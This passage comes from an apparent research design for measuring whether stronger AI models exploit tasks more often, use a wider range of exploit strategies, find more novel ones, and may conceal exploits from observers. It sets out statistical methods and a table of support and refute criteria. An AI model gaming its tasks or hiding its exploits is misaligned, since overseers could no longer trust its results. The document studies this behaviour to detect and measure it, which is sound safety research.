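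Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the variation they share. If the models' exploit rates vary equally across ladders and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the difference. Pairing works only if both models attempt the same ladders, which is another reason to match difficulty by changing the level instead of the task.

Testing many models also increases the risk of false positives. Ten models allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and about two of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, corrects for this across every pair, including those that researchers might otherwise leave out of their report.

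### Results that would support or refute each claim

Failing to find a rise doesn't refute the claim that there is one. If the estimated change in the exploit rate has a 95% confidence interval from −1 to +6 percentage points, the data are compatible with both no rise and a large one. The researchers should therefore choose in advance the smallest rise that would matter, such as 2 percentage points for every 10 points on the ECI. They can reject a rise of that size only if the whole interval lies below it. The other three claims need similar thresholds.

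For the repertoire and for what observers foresee, the study can use the estimates of unseen kinds and the surprisal scores described earlier.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit rate rises | On matched tasks, the rate corrected for missed exploits rises by more than the threshold, in the controlled models and within most developers' models | The whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, and tests with known exploits show that better concealment can't explain this |
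| The repertoire widens | In equal numbers of runs, stronger models use more distinct kinds of strategy, and the estimates of unseen kinds don't reverse the order | Stronger models use as many kinds or fewer, on tasks that several different strategies can solve |
| Working strategies become more novel | On tasks that weak and strong models can both complete, a larger share of the strong models' successful strategies is missing from the record at their training cut-off | The share stays the same or falls, even if the number of new strategies rises because the models succeed more often |
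| Observers foresee fewer strategies | The same observers give the successful strategies of stronger models lower probabilities, and the models' own randomness doesn't explain the difference | Observers predict stronger models' successful strategies equally well or better, or the extra surprise comes only from randomness |
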